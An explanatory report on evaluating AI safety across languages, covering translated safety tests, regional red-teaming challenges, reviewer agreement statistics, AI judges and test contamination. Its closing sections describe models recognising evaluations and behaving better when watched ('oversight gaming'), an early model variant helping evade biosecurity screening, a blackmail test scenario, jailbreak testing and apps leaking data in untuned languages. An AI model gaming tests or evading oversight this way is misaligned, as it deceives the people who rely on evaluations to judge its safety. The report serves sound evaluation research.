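The largest official exercise of this kind used translated tests. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The organisers, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published a first account in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

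They began with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. They translated these or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another model rated each reply as acceptable or not, and human annotators checked the ratings.

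Vij and colleagues do not say which results belong to which model. On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where annotators accepted only about half of at least one model's replies in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

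These scores come from single runs of two models that are now old, and Vij and colleagues call the scores indicative. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) nevertheless cites the exercise as evidence that safety training can degrade outside English. The speakers' comments on the test itself will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

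Canada's reviewers, for example, judged the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so no infringement was possible there. The translation was accurate, so only someone thinking about Canadian law would have noticed the problem.

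Speakers also noticed refusals that the AI judge missed. Models often avoided a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. Japanese annotators counted 152 refusals among one model's 400 replies to a set of prompts, while the judge counted 67. They also rated 81 of the replies unacceptable, including 40 that the judge had accepted. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have nudged them towards agreement, so the judge may have missed even more. Reviewers in Kenya found a Kiswahili reply that the judge had not counted as a refusal, although it began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

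The network's next exercise, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, moved on to AI agents and covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

### Local experts as test writers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) let local experts write the prompts. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries in November 2024 to look for cultural bias in AI models. Deliberately looking for a model's failures in this way is called red teaming.

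Beforehand, IMDA asked participants for at least ten examples of bias and had them vote on the kinds that mattered most in their countries. Indian participants added caste to the standard list, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

Participants then questioned Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION as ordinary users might, first in English and then in a regional language. Each country's participants tested three of the four models, which were given code names. Participants earned more points for exposing a bias with fewer prompts, because IMDA wanted to turn the results into single-question tests.

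In one English example, a participant asked the model for a conversation between three suitably named Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A local reader recognises a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each matched with an ethnic stereotype, but a reviewer unfamiliar with Singapore might see nothing wrong.

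The Thai team tested a model with an idiom that translates literally as "old chicken, mother snakehead fish" and often describes someone who has become clever through experience. The team gave the model a false, insulting explanation about stubborn older women, and the model repeated it. A reviewer couldn't tell from an English translation of the exchange that the explanation is wrong.

Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that participants flagged as biased. They accepted 67.2% of those in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But these percentages cover only flagged replies, so they measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often models showed bias. The annotators also differed, since people affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies and each country's own annotator scored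 the rest. Annotators accepted more than twice as many replies in regional languages as in English, 927 against 408, but IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills partly explain this.

IMDA repeated the exercise online in December 2024 with 308 people, then ran a follow-up in 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. The follow-up tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that apps leaked sooner in languages their makers had not tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour to make an app leak in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. IMDA promised full results later in the year.

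### Local experts as editors

Azime and colleagues gave speakers a different role in AfriGuard, which has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages. AI drafted nearly all of the text. After consulting two specialists in African AI ethics and governance, the team defined ten categories of harm. They then had Grok 3 invent situations in English for each country, such as a local political dispute, and write two safe and two unsafe requests for each situation.

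Three native speakers per language judged whether the situations were plausible and true to their country, and labelled the requests. Google's software then translated everything, and speakers corrected the translations. AfriGuard is therefore closer to an adapted test than to a locally written one. Speakers could reject a false detail, but they were less likely to add a danger missing from Grok's output. Azime and colleagues had a good reason for this arrangement, since it reduced the amount of disturbing material people had to handle.

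The ten languages were chosen partly because qualified annotators were available. This is practical, but it makes the languages with the fewest annotators the least likely to get a test. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts languages into four levels of readiness for safety testing, and it could have a similar effect if funders started with the most ready languages.

### Why lived experience can improve a measurement

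Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, make the general argument that involving "lived-experience experts", people who know a system's effects first-hand, can make results more reliable. Many researchers accept that involving them is fair but worry that it will make results less reliable. Matias and Price name five parts of an evaluation that it can improve: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation.

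Equipoise here involves getting parties with opposing interests to commit to a fair test, whatever the result. Participants contribute to explanation by suggesting why a system behaves as it does, as the Kenyan reviewers did when they traced odd replies to misunderstood Swahili. They can contribute to measurement by helping choose the categories and labels. They can improve inference by pointing out events that would distort a comparison, such as a change to a website halfway through an experiment. They can also improve interpretation by explaining what a result means for the people it affects.

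A project in Chicago shows how measurement can improve. Price recounts it in *The Data are Clear*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which she directs and which worked on the project. For years, the city's police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. After a judge ordered the release of the full texts in 2020, hundreds of volunteers helped to read and categorise them, and researchers trained a model on the volunteers' categories. Some complaints that volunteers classed as sexual assault had appeared in the police summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police's categories would have repeated these mistakes.

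The case shows that people outside an institution can find errors that its own staff missed or had reason to overlook. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether paid researchers reading the same texts would have found the same errors. Matias and Price chose their examples, several of them from their own work, so the evidence doesn't fully support the newsletter's title.

### Coverage and representativeness

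Critics of such projects can fairly object that a few volunteers do not represent a language community. Japan's six participants in the Singapore challenge came from two universities, two national bodies and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). IMDA itself warns that its small groups may not reflect the variety within each country.

A few speakers can find many of the problems in a test, even though they are too few for a reliable estimate of how common each problem is. Suppose an item contains an insult that 30% of a language's speakers would recognise. If an institute shows it to six speakers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them notices the insult is $1 - 0.7^6$, or about 88%. But if three of the six say they are offended, the share of all speakers who would be offended could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

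Coverage still depends on who the six reviewers are. If mainly farmers know the insult and all six reviewers work at universities, they will probably miss it, and adding six more academics would hardly help. An institute should therefore look for people with different experiences, including some with no link to a university. It also shouldn't assume that text is harmless because no reviewer flagged it. AfriGuard used three speakers for each language, and even three chosen at random would miss the insult about a third of the time.

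Some decisions need a representative group. *Who should I involve in my research and why*, a paper on involving patients in health research, recommends choosing people with the most relevant experience when the aim is to learn from them, and asking the wider public about the fair use of public money. Singapore's organisers used the same small groups both to find examples of bias and to vote on which kinds mattered most. One example proves that a model can produce a stereotype, whoever found it, but the votes are much weaker evidence of which kinds matter most. For instance, China's participants gave religion a low priority, and a group with more members of religious minorities might have disagreed.

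### Pay, credit, consent and control

Contributors to AfriGuard signed consent forms before they started, and received safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. They earned more than the average daily wage in their country, which is a low benchmark for bilingual people with specialist knowledge. An institute could instead pay them what it would pay a consultant in its own country for the same review. Singapore's 2026 challenge awarded prizes to the best participants. Prizes can attract talented people, but someone who spends a day establishing that an app behaves well, which an institute also needs to know, wins nothing.

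Azime and colleagues thank 30 annotators and translators by name, but none of them is an author. Authorship could matter later, because maintainers who prefer credible sources may turn away people without an academic record. But AfriGuard includes material on ethnic tensions and political grievances, so being named could also expose the people who labelled it, and some may prefer to stay anonymous.

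Control over the data is harder to arrange. Azime and colleagues published AfriGuard online, with a separate portion for training models. In one experiment, training on such data raised a small model's score for distinguishing safe and unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. Many contributors would presumably welcome this, since it could make the models their families use safer. Others might object to a company profiting from their work, or to outsiders rewriting an item about their community. Nobody can withdraw a public dataset once people have copied it, so contributors and institutes need to agree before publication on who may use the items and for what purposes, and on who can approve changes.

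## Checking a test that few reviewers can read

The tests that would add the most coverage are often the ones an institute is least able to check. An institute can easily find people to check yet another English hacking test, but it learns little from adding one. A first Yoruba test of poisoning advice could reveal much more, but perhaps nobody on the staff can read it.

The usual remedy for unreliable reviewers is to ask more people, but many languages have too few who are qualified. Even with about 27 people looking at each image, Snapshot Serengeti misidentified many rare animals. An institute looking for people who know Yoruba, understand poisonings and have a few days to spare may find two or three, and in a smaller language it may find one. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) describes a 500-question exam in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya, for which one recruit was both coordinator and translator.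 *AFRICAPTION* (2025), which describes a set of image captions in African languages, reports 102 ratings from Yoruba speakers but only two from Ewe speakers. Users often can't tell how little checking was done. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* examined 25 portions of such datasets, each in Hausa, Swahili or French, and found that only six came with a figure for how far human reviewers in that language agreed.

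Audits have found that error rates vary widely between languages. For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a commercial service translated MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, into African languages. Reviewers then corrected 4.9% of the Sesotho questions and 65.3% of the Shona ones. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), native speakers rechecked sentences from FLORES+, a standard set for testing translation software. In Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, they found one correct sentence and 13 critical errors. For *PISA-Bench* (2025), native speakers checked 50 machine-translated items in each of Chinese, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and found no errors in 76 to 88% of them.

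The worst faults are easy to find. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), volunteers inspected up to 100 lines from each of 205 collections of web text, and 15 of the samples did not contain one correct sentence. Volunteers who didn't know a language could often tell, with a dictionary and an internet search, that the text was in the wrong language or was not language at all. This check won't catch a fluent sentence that gives the wrong advice, and evaluations are usually made more carefully than web text. But the check can take as little as two minutes, so an institute should always do it.

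### What a second speaker adds

A second speaker who reviews the items without seeing the first speaker's verdicts can catch slips, unnatural wording and false local details. Even professionals make enough mistakes to justify the cost of a second review. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three experienced linguists per language wrote sentences for a grammar test in 30 languages and checked one another's work. They rejected about one sentence in six. This rate may be unusually high, because the project paid only for sentences that fooled AI models, which gave the writers a reason to submit doubtful ones.

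Two independent reviews also give a rough idea of how many faults both speakers missed. Suppose the first speaker finds 12 faults in the poisoning evaluation and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first speaker found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the faults, there are

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

in total. The speakers have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, or if both speakers learned the same wrong fact.

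In *Bridging the Gap*, at least one of two evaluators called 5.3% of the final translations completely wrong, but both did so for only 0.2%. The researchers found this reassuring, but it also means that when one evaluator called a translation completely wrong, the other almost never agreed. Either most of these verdicts were false alarms or each evaluator missed most of the bad translations. A third speaker would have had to review the disputed translations to find out which. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of database queries in Indian languages, two native speakers judge each item independently and a third settles every disagreement.

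### Why a fixed agreement threshold can reject a sound test

Researchers often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two Yoruba speakers each mark 90% of the poisoning items acceptable and agree on 90% of them. If they had handed out these verdicts at random, they would both have accepted 81% of the items and both rejected 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and

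$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

An institute that required a kappa of at least 0.6 would reject this test. If the speakers had found half of the items unacceptable and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.8, and the test would pass despite being much worse. Kappa can also fall as a test improves. If each speaker accepts 98% of the items and they agree on 97%, kappa is about 0.23.

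*AfriSyCo* (2026) reports verdicts from two native speakers per language on six question templates each. The Hausa speakers agreed on five of the six, for a kappa of 0.67. The Swahili speakers agreed on all six, but their kappa is undefined because they gave every template the same verdict, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. A rule requiring a kappa of 0.6 would have accepted the Hausa templates but could not have been applied to the Swahili ones. With only six templates, one changed verdict can also change kappa a lot.

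The score also depends on the formula. One variant, free-marginal kappa, assumes that people who guess would choose each verdict equally often, and gives 0.8 for the two Yoruba speakers instead of 0.44. An institute would learn more from the raw counts: how many items both speakers accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each rejected alone.

Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. Cantonese has around a dozen spoken dialects and no standard spelling, so a sentence that reads well in Hong Kong might look wrong to a speaker from elsewhere. Burkert and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish. That is sensible for a grammar test, but a safety institute can't do the same, because people also ask chatbots for advice in Kurdish.

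Reviewers may also disagree about values. In one dataset covered by *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Kenyan fact-checkers sorted hostile passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, and they agreed only slightly (kappa = 0.13). The auditors blame the categories, which came from a scale for comparing countries, rather than the fact-checkers. This is plausible, since trained local people are unlikely to be that careless, but the auditors did not test it by giving the same people better categories.

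Reviewers can reveal such causes by recording why they reject an item. *SEATauBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, includes instructions not to mark a translation as faulty just because the reviewer would have worded it differently. The audit design in *XHotpotQA* (2026) grades errors by their consequences, from cosmetic ones to those that make the label wrong. The maintainers can ignore a disagreement among the Yoruba speakers about a comma. But if the speakers disagree about whether "take him to the nearest hospital" is good advice in a village a day's journey from any hospital, the maintainers should keep both opinions and ask someone who treats poisoned children there.

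### Back-translation and parallel items

An English-speaking reviewer can have the Yoruba items translated back into English and compare the result with the originals. Survey researchers have used this method, called back-translation, for decades. It works well for plain errors of content, such as a missing sentence or a wrong dose. In *AskQE* (2025), researchers planted errors in translations and asked GPT-4 whether each one was still visible after back-translation. GPT-4 judged that about 87% of omissions and 90% of altered meanings were still visible. No person confirmed its answers, and the rates would probably be lower in languages that translation software handles badly.

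Back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose a program translates the English item "Should I make him bring it up?" word for word, so that the Yoruba parent asks about carrying something upstairs. Another word-for-word translation restores "bring it up", and the English reviewer sees a perfect match. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) mentions early research in which the idiom "tit for tat" was badly translated but came back intact in the same way. It also cites a study of 52 people in which back-translation made users more confident in their translations but didn't improve them. But in a study with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did. An institute can use it to look for dangerous mistakes, but shouldn't treat a clean result as proof of a good translation.

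A poor result can be equally hard to interpret. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate difficult English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.88 for German but 0.29 for Fijian. If a Fijian test comes back as nonsense, the back-translation may be entirely to blame. The best recent models do much better, scoring roughly 0.74 across the least-resourced languages. Some errors were subtle, and models often lost track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed".

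Three small AI models scored these round trips, and their average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists, even for the least-resourced languages. The linguists saw only the two English texts, though, so the result shows that AI can compare English with English, but not whether the Fijian translation in between was any good.

Back-translation can also help a busy speaker decide what to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on English translations from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. The 20% of passages with the worst back-translation scores contained 67% of the major errors. A simpler score, based partly on how unusual the source text was, found 71%. Both results come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with risky passages, so both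 methods may do worse on an ordinary test.

If the test also exists in English, the institute can run both versions and compare the results item by item. English speakers can check the labels, code and scorer, which leaves the Yoruba speakers free to check the language. An item that several models pass in English and fail in Yoruba deserves a closer look, since either the models are weaker in Yoruba or the translation is faulty. Researchers can use the reviews in *IndicDBBench* to help separate these explanations, by recalculating the gap between languages on only the items that both reviewers judged to have the same meaning.

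The parallel version can be in a language other than English. For *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in African languages, some translators worked from French, which they knew better, and consulted the English when the French was unclear. But parallel items won't reveal a fault that leaves the score unchanged. A model may answer a garbled question by telling the parent to call a doctor, and the scorer may pass that answer as it passed the good English one.

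### How many items a speaker has to read

A speaker who can't read the whole test can read a random sample. If 5% of the items in a large test are faulty, the chance that 59 randomly chosen items include no faulty one is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. So if she reads 59 items and finds no fault, the institute can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the test's items are faulty, provided she would have caught every fault.

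If she catches only 70% of faults, then in a test with 5% faulty items, each item she reads has a 3.5% chance of leading her to report a fault. She therefore needs

$$(1 - 0.7 \times 0.05)^n \le 0.05,$$

which takes 85 items. *SEATauBench* required its reviewers to read 90 or 91 units each, which would be enough even at this catch rate. The validators of UbuntuGuard, a dataset in ten African languages, had much less to go on. According to *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs in Hausa and another 20 in Swahili were checked in the same way. Even a perfect reviewer who found nothing wrong with 20 pairs could not rule out a fault rate of 13%.

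A rule that allows no faults will also reject many good tests. If only 1% of the items are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault will find at least one among 59 items about 45% of the time. An institute can allow one fault and keep the same level of confidence, but it has to decide this beforehand and have the reviewer read 93 items.

The calculation also treats every fault as equally important. If 20 of the 200 poisoning items concern life-threatening emergencies, a random sample of 59 will include only about six of them. The speaker should read all 20 and then sample from the rest. She can also read items that software has flagged, as long as the maintainers don't count these as part of the random sample. For *IndicDBBench*, the researchers mixed flagged and randomly chosen items so that reviewers couldn't tell which had been flagged.

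The maintainers can estimate what share of faults a Yoruba-speaking reviewer catches by adding control items with planted errors. Someone who doesn't know Yoruba can make crude errors, for instance by swapping two translations or changing 5 millilitres to 50. Subtler errors, such as using a word that means "cough" instead of "vomit", have to be written by another Yoruba speaker. If all the planted errors are crude, the control items will overstate the share of faults that a hasty reviewer catches.

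Ten control items are again too few to measure her detection rate precisely. If she catches seven, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93%. At 35%, she would have to read 170 items without finding a fault, twice as many as at 70%. Planted errors also can't test whether she would catch the kinds of error that the person planting them didn't think of.

### Where machine translation and AI judges fall short

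Automatic scores for translation quality are a weak substitute for people who speak the language. Institutes will be tempted to use them where speakers are scarce, because software can score every item. In every *IndicDBBench* language except Marathi, between 76 and 89% of the estimated errors were in translations that the automatic screen had passed. For some languages, the scores barely track human judgement. *IrokoBench* cites a rank correlation of 0.06 between the two for Twi, a Ghanaian language that the scoring model was not trained on.

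Language models can check more thoroughly, but much depends on what the maintainers ask them to look for. For *Translate-R1* (2026), a Claude Opus model read 2,289 translated items and found 98.4% of them sound. Its instructions covered the script, the label format, whether the English was related to the translation, and whether the answers were plausible, so an item with a mistranslated remedy could still pass.

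Models also tend to miss grammatical errors. When Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences were correct, the two best were right about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. But the linguists had chosen sentences that fooled AI, and the same models did far better on ordinary ones. An AI reviewer may therefore save a speaker some time when it reports an error in a Yoruba item, but its finding no error is only weak evidence that the item is sound.

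Even a perfect set of test items can produce a wrong score if the AI judge that scores the model's replies makes mistakes. In the safety institutes' joint test, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The Japanese result shows that a judge can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of training data. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often marked as acceptable. The institutes used two judges instead of one in their next exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), but the judges' scores still differed most from people's in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi.

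Newer studies give mixed results:

| Study | Languages | How the AI judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Hindi, Bengali, Marathi | Kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 on safety labels, from a 5% sample |
| *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) | Swahili | Agreed with one native speaker 95% of the time |
| *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) | Ten African languages | Usually gave language lessons lower scores than native speakers did |
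| *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) | Five African languages, including Hausa | Rarely marked the same passages in AI-written stories |

The disagreements in the Swahili test were not trivial, even though the result looks excellent. The judge treated "they're still learning" and "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar, while the native speaker found the Swahili phrase much harsher. In the study of stories, the judge's Hausa passages matched people's with a score of only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched its own with a score of 0.82 when researchers ran it again. Getting the same answer from a judge several times therefore doesn't show that the answer is right. People also disagreed with one another about the stories, so no judge could have matched all of them.

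In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and found an average kappa of about 0.3 between a model's verdicts in different languages. This figure makes the judges look more erratic than they were because, as in the poisoning example, kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the correct answers in a reading test, but its kappa there was only 0.14. It did worse on other tasks, accepting only 75% of correct answers to maths problems and 56% of correct summaries. These models are now old, and an institute should test its current judge before assuming the same error rates.

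Researchers often skip that test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) found that eight of the 33 papers it surveyed, all of which used AI judges, had not checked the judge against people or known answers. Others had checked it in only some of the languages they used it for. One team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

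A judge's errors can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives safe advice in 75% of its English replies and 70% of its Yoruba replies. The judge passes 95% of safe replies in both languages, but it also passes unsafe ones, 10% of them in English and 40% in Yoruba. The English score will be $0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.25$, or about 74%, and the Yoruba score $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.30$, or about 79%. The model looks safer in Yoruba, although it is less safe. If speakers label a random sample of the replies, the institute can estimate the two error rates and correct the score:

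$$\text{true safe rate} = \frac{\text{reported score} - \text{share of unsafe replies passed}}{\text{share of safe replies passed} - \text{share of unsafe replies passed}}.$$

For Yoruba, this gives $(0.785 - 0.40)/(0.95 - 0.40)$, or 70%. The sample has to include enough unsafe replies to estimate the second error rate. If speakers label 100 replies from a model that is safe 95% of the time, only about five will be unsafe.

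### Admitting a test before anyone has fully reviewed it

Suppose one Yoruba speaker has read a sample of the items and the back-translations look fine, but no second speaker is available. The maintainers can exclude the test until they find one, or admit it provisionally with a label listing the missing checks.

The strongest argument for exclusion is that a bad test can make a model look safe. Suppose 60 of the 200 items are so garbled that the model only replies that it doesn't understand and suggests seeing a doctor. The scorer passes all 60 replies. If the model gives safe advice on half of the 140 readable items, it scores 65% overall, though it was safe on only 50% of the items it could understand. Without a score, the institute would at least have known that it had no evidence about the model's safety in Yoruba.

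Labels also fail to reach some readers. UbuntuGuard sets a minimum of 70 for its automatic measure of translation quality, and the Hausa versions of its policy documents scored 66. It reports the score but still includes the documents in its released dataset, which covers ten African languages. Someone who reads only that the dataset covers ten languages won't learn about the low score. A funder may conclude that Hausa already has a good test and pay for one in another language.

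However, excluding a test doesn't give the institute a better one. Its staff will probably use the English score instead, which can be 44 points too high, as AfriGuard's results for Llama 3.1 8B show. Requiring two or three qualified reviewers also puts the languages with the fewest reviewers at the greatest disadvantage, and some may never meet the requirement. A test that people can see and use may attract speakers who will correct it. One version of the *XHotpotQA* dataset takes this open approach, keeping faulty items and flagging them.

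A poor test can also reveal a real danger. If a parent asks in Yoruba what to do for a child who has drunk kerosene, and the model's reply is to make the child vomit, a Yoruba speaker only has to confirm what the question and the reply mean to show that the advice is dangerous, even if many other items are faulty. Checking failures takes little of the speaker's time. If the model fails 20 items, she has to read only those replies to find out which failures are real. To confirm that the model is safe, she would also have to check the replies that passed and whether the items made sense.

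Provisional admission is therefore the better policy if institutes use such tests to look for failures and not to declare a model safe. The maintainers can keep provisional scores out of averages and have the software print the label beside every score. The label should be specific, for example: "One speaker, from Ibadan, read 59 random items and found no faults. She caught seven of ten planted errors. Nobody has checked the scorer in Yoruba." If the speaker's true catch rate is 70%, a user could calculate from this label that as many as 7% of the items may still be faulty.

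## Leaks and manipulation of open tests

Suppose the maintainers publish all 200 items of the poisoning evaluation, with the labels and the scorer. Within a month, users find two wrong labels that nobody would have noticed in a private file. But the files are now on the web, where AI companies collect training data. A company may collect them by accident, or a developer who wants a good score may train on them deliberately. Either way, this contamination, as researchers call it, can raise the next model's score without improving the advice it gives parents.

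### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of the items right by ability alone, but has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of them. If it gets every memorised item right and a share $p$ of the rest, its score is

$$s = c + (1 - c)p.$$

If a model gives safe advice half the time ($p = 0.5$) and $c = 0.2$, it scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, or 60%.

The institute sees only the 60%. To find out how much of it is memory, it needs a held-out test, whose items the public and the developers have never seen. If the model scores $h$ on the held-out items, and $h$ is a fair estimate of $p$, then

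$$c = \frac{s - h}{1 - h}.$$

Here that gives $(0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.2$. The estimate is very imprecise for small tests. With 200 items in each set, the 95% range for $c$ is about 2 to 38%, and with 2,000 in each it is still about 14 to 26%. If the institute only wants to know how capable the model is, it can use the held-out score alone.

The formula works only if the two sets are equally hard. If the held-out items are harder, a model that has memorised nothing could score 60% on the public set and 50% on the held-out one, and the formula would wrongly give $c$ = 20%. The nurse's colleagues can prevent this by writing 400 items together and splitting them at random before publishing half. If the test is already public, the institute can run both sets on a model trained before the public items appeared. If that model shows the same ten-point gap, the gap comes from the items' difficulty.

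The held-out items also have to stay secret. If the model has memorised a tenth of them too, $h$ rises to 55% and the estimate of $c$ drops to 11%. The formula is also accurate only if the memorised items are typical. If the model could have answered all of them anyway, its score on the public items stays at 50% and the estimate of $c$ is zero, although the model has memorised a fifth of the test. Training on the public items can also teach habits that raise both scores, such as mentioning a helpline in every reply, and the gap between the scores then understates how much the training inflated the public one.

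Wrong labels can sometimes expose contamination without a held-out set. On a test with 5% wrong labels, for example, a score of 99% suggests that the model has learned the answer key.

OpenAI faced possible contamination in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the model might have learned about old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. That version will have the same problem once newer models train on data from summer 2026. New vulnerabilities may also be easier or harder to exploit than old ones, so the gap between a model's scores on the two versions can't give a clean estimate of $c$.

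Contamination of a test of dangerous abilities like this one makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Contamination of a test of safe behaviour is worse for an institute because it makes the model look safer than it is.

### Passing a safety test without becoming safer

A safety test usually rewards one kind of response to a fixed list of prompts, and a model can learn to give that response to those prompts alone. If a developer trains on the 200 poisoning items, the model may stop recommending vomiting after a dishwasher tablet but still recommend it after drain cleaner. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that safety benchmarks in general measure resistance to specific prompts, which people then describe as safety.

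SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where a fresh test would have been useful. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. OpenAI may have fixed the general weakness or only the behaviour SecureBio had described, and either fix could produce a perfect result on the same task. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the early result didn't mean the public would have received such help.

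For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution. AI attackers wrote the test prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that had learned only the familiar attacker's style should do worse on that half. But OpenAI chose both attackers, so an institute would want to add one that OpenAI has never seen.

### Models that recognise a test

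A model may also behave better during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Journalists have written so much about the blackmail scenario in the Inspect Evals library that the scenario is probably in a new model's training data. Models can also respond to cues such as an implausibly neat plot, which can appear in secret tests too.

One of the main findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, though the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, sees the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His argument holds only if recognising a test raises a model's score.

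There is evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. When researchers suppressed the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, it misbehaved more in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert behaviour. OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

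Reported rates of test recognition are high. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. For an earlier Anthropic model, remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports internal signs of recognition in about 29% of transcripts, even when the model wrote nothing about it. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two models. They also don't show how often recognition changed a result. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how a grader or monitor will respond, from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

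The contamination formula also describes how recognising tests affects a safety score. If a model recognises 40% of the items as tests and is safe on all of those, but on only 70% of the rest, it scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$. A held-out set won't reveal the problem if the model recognises 40% of the new items as well.

Making the scenarios more realistic may help more. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its tool for automated alignment tests, and added a classifier that checks for realism. In trials with ten models, both measures reduced how often AI judges found signs in the transcripts that a model had recognised the test. Some models may still have recognised the tests without mentioning it, as Claude Mythos Preview apparently did.

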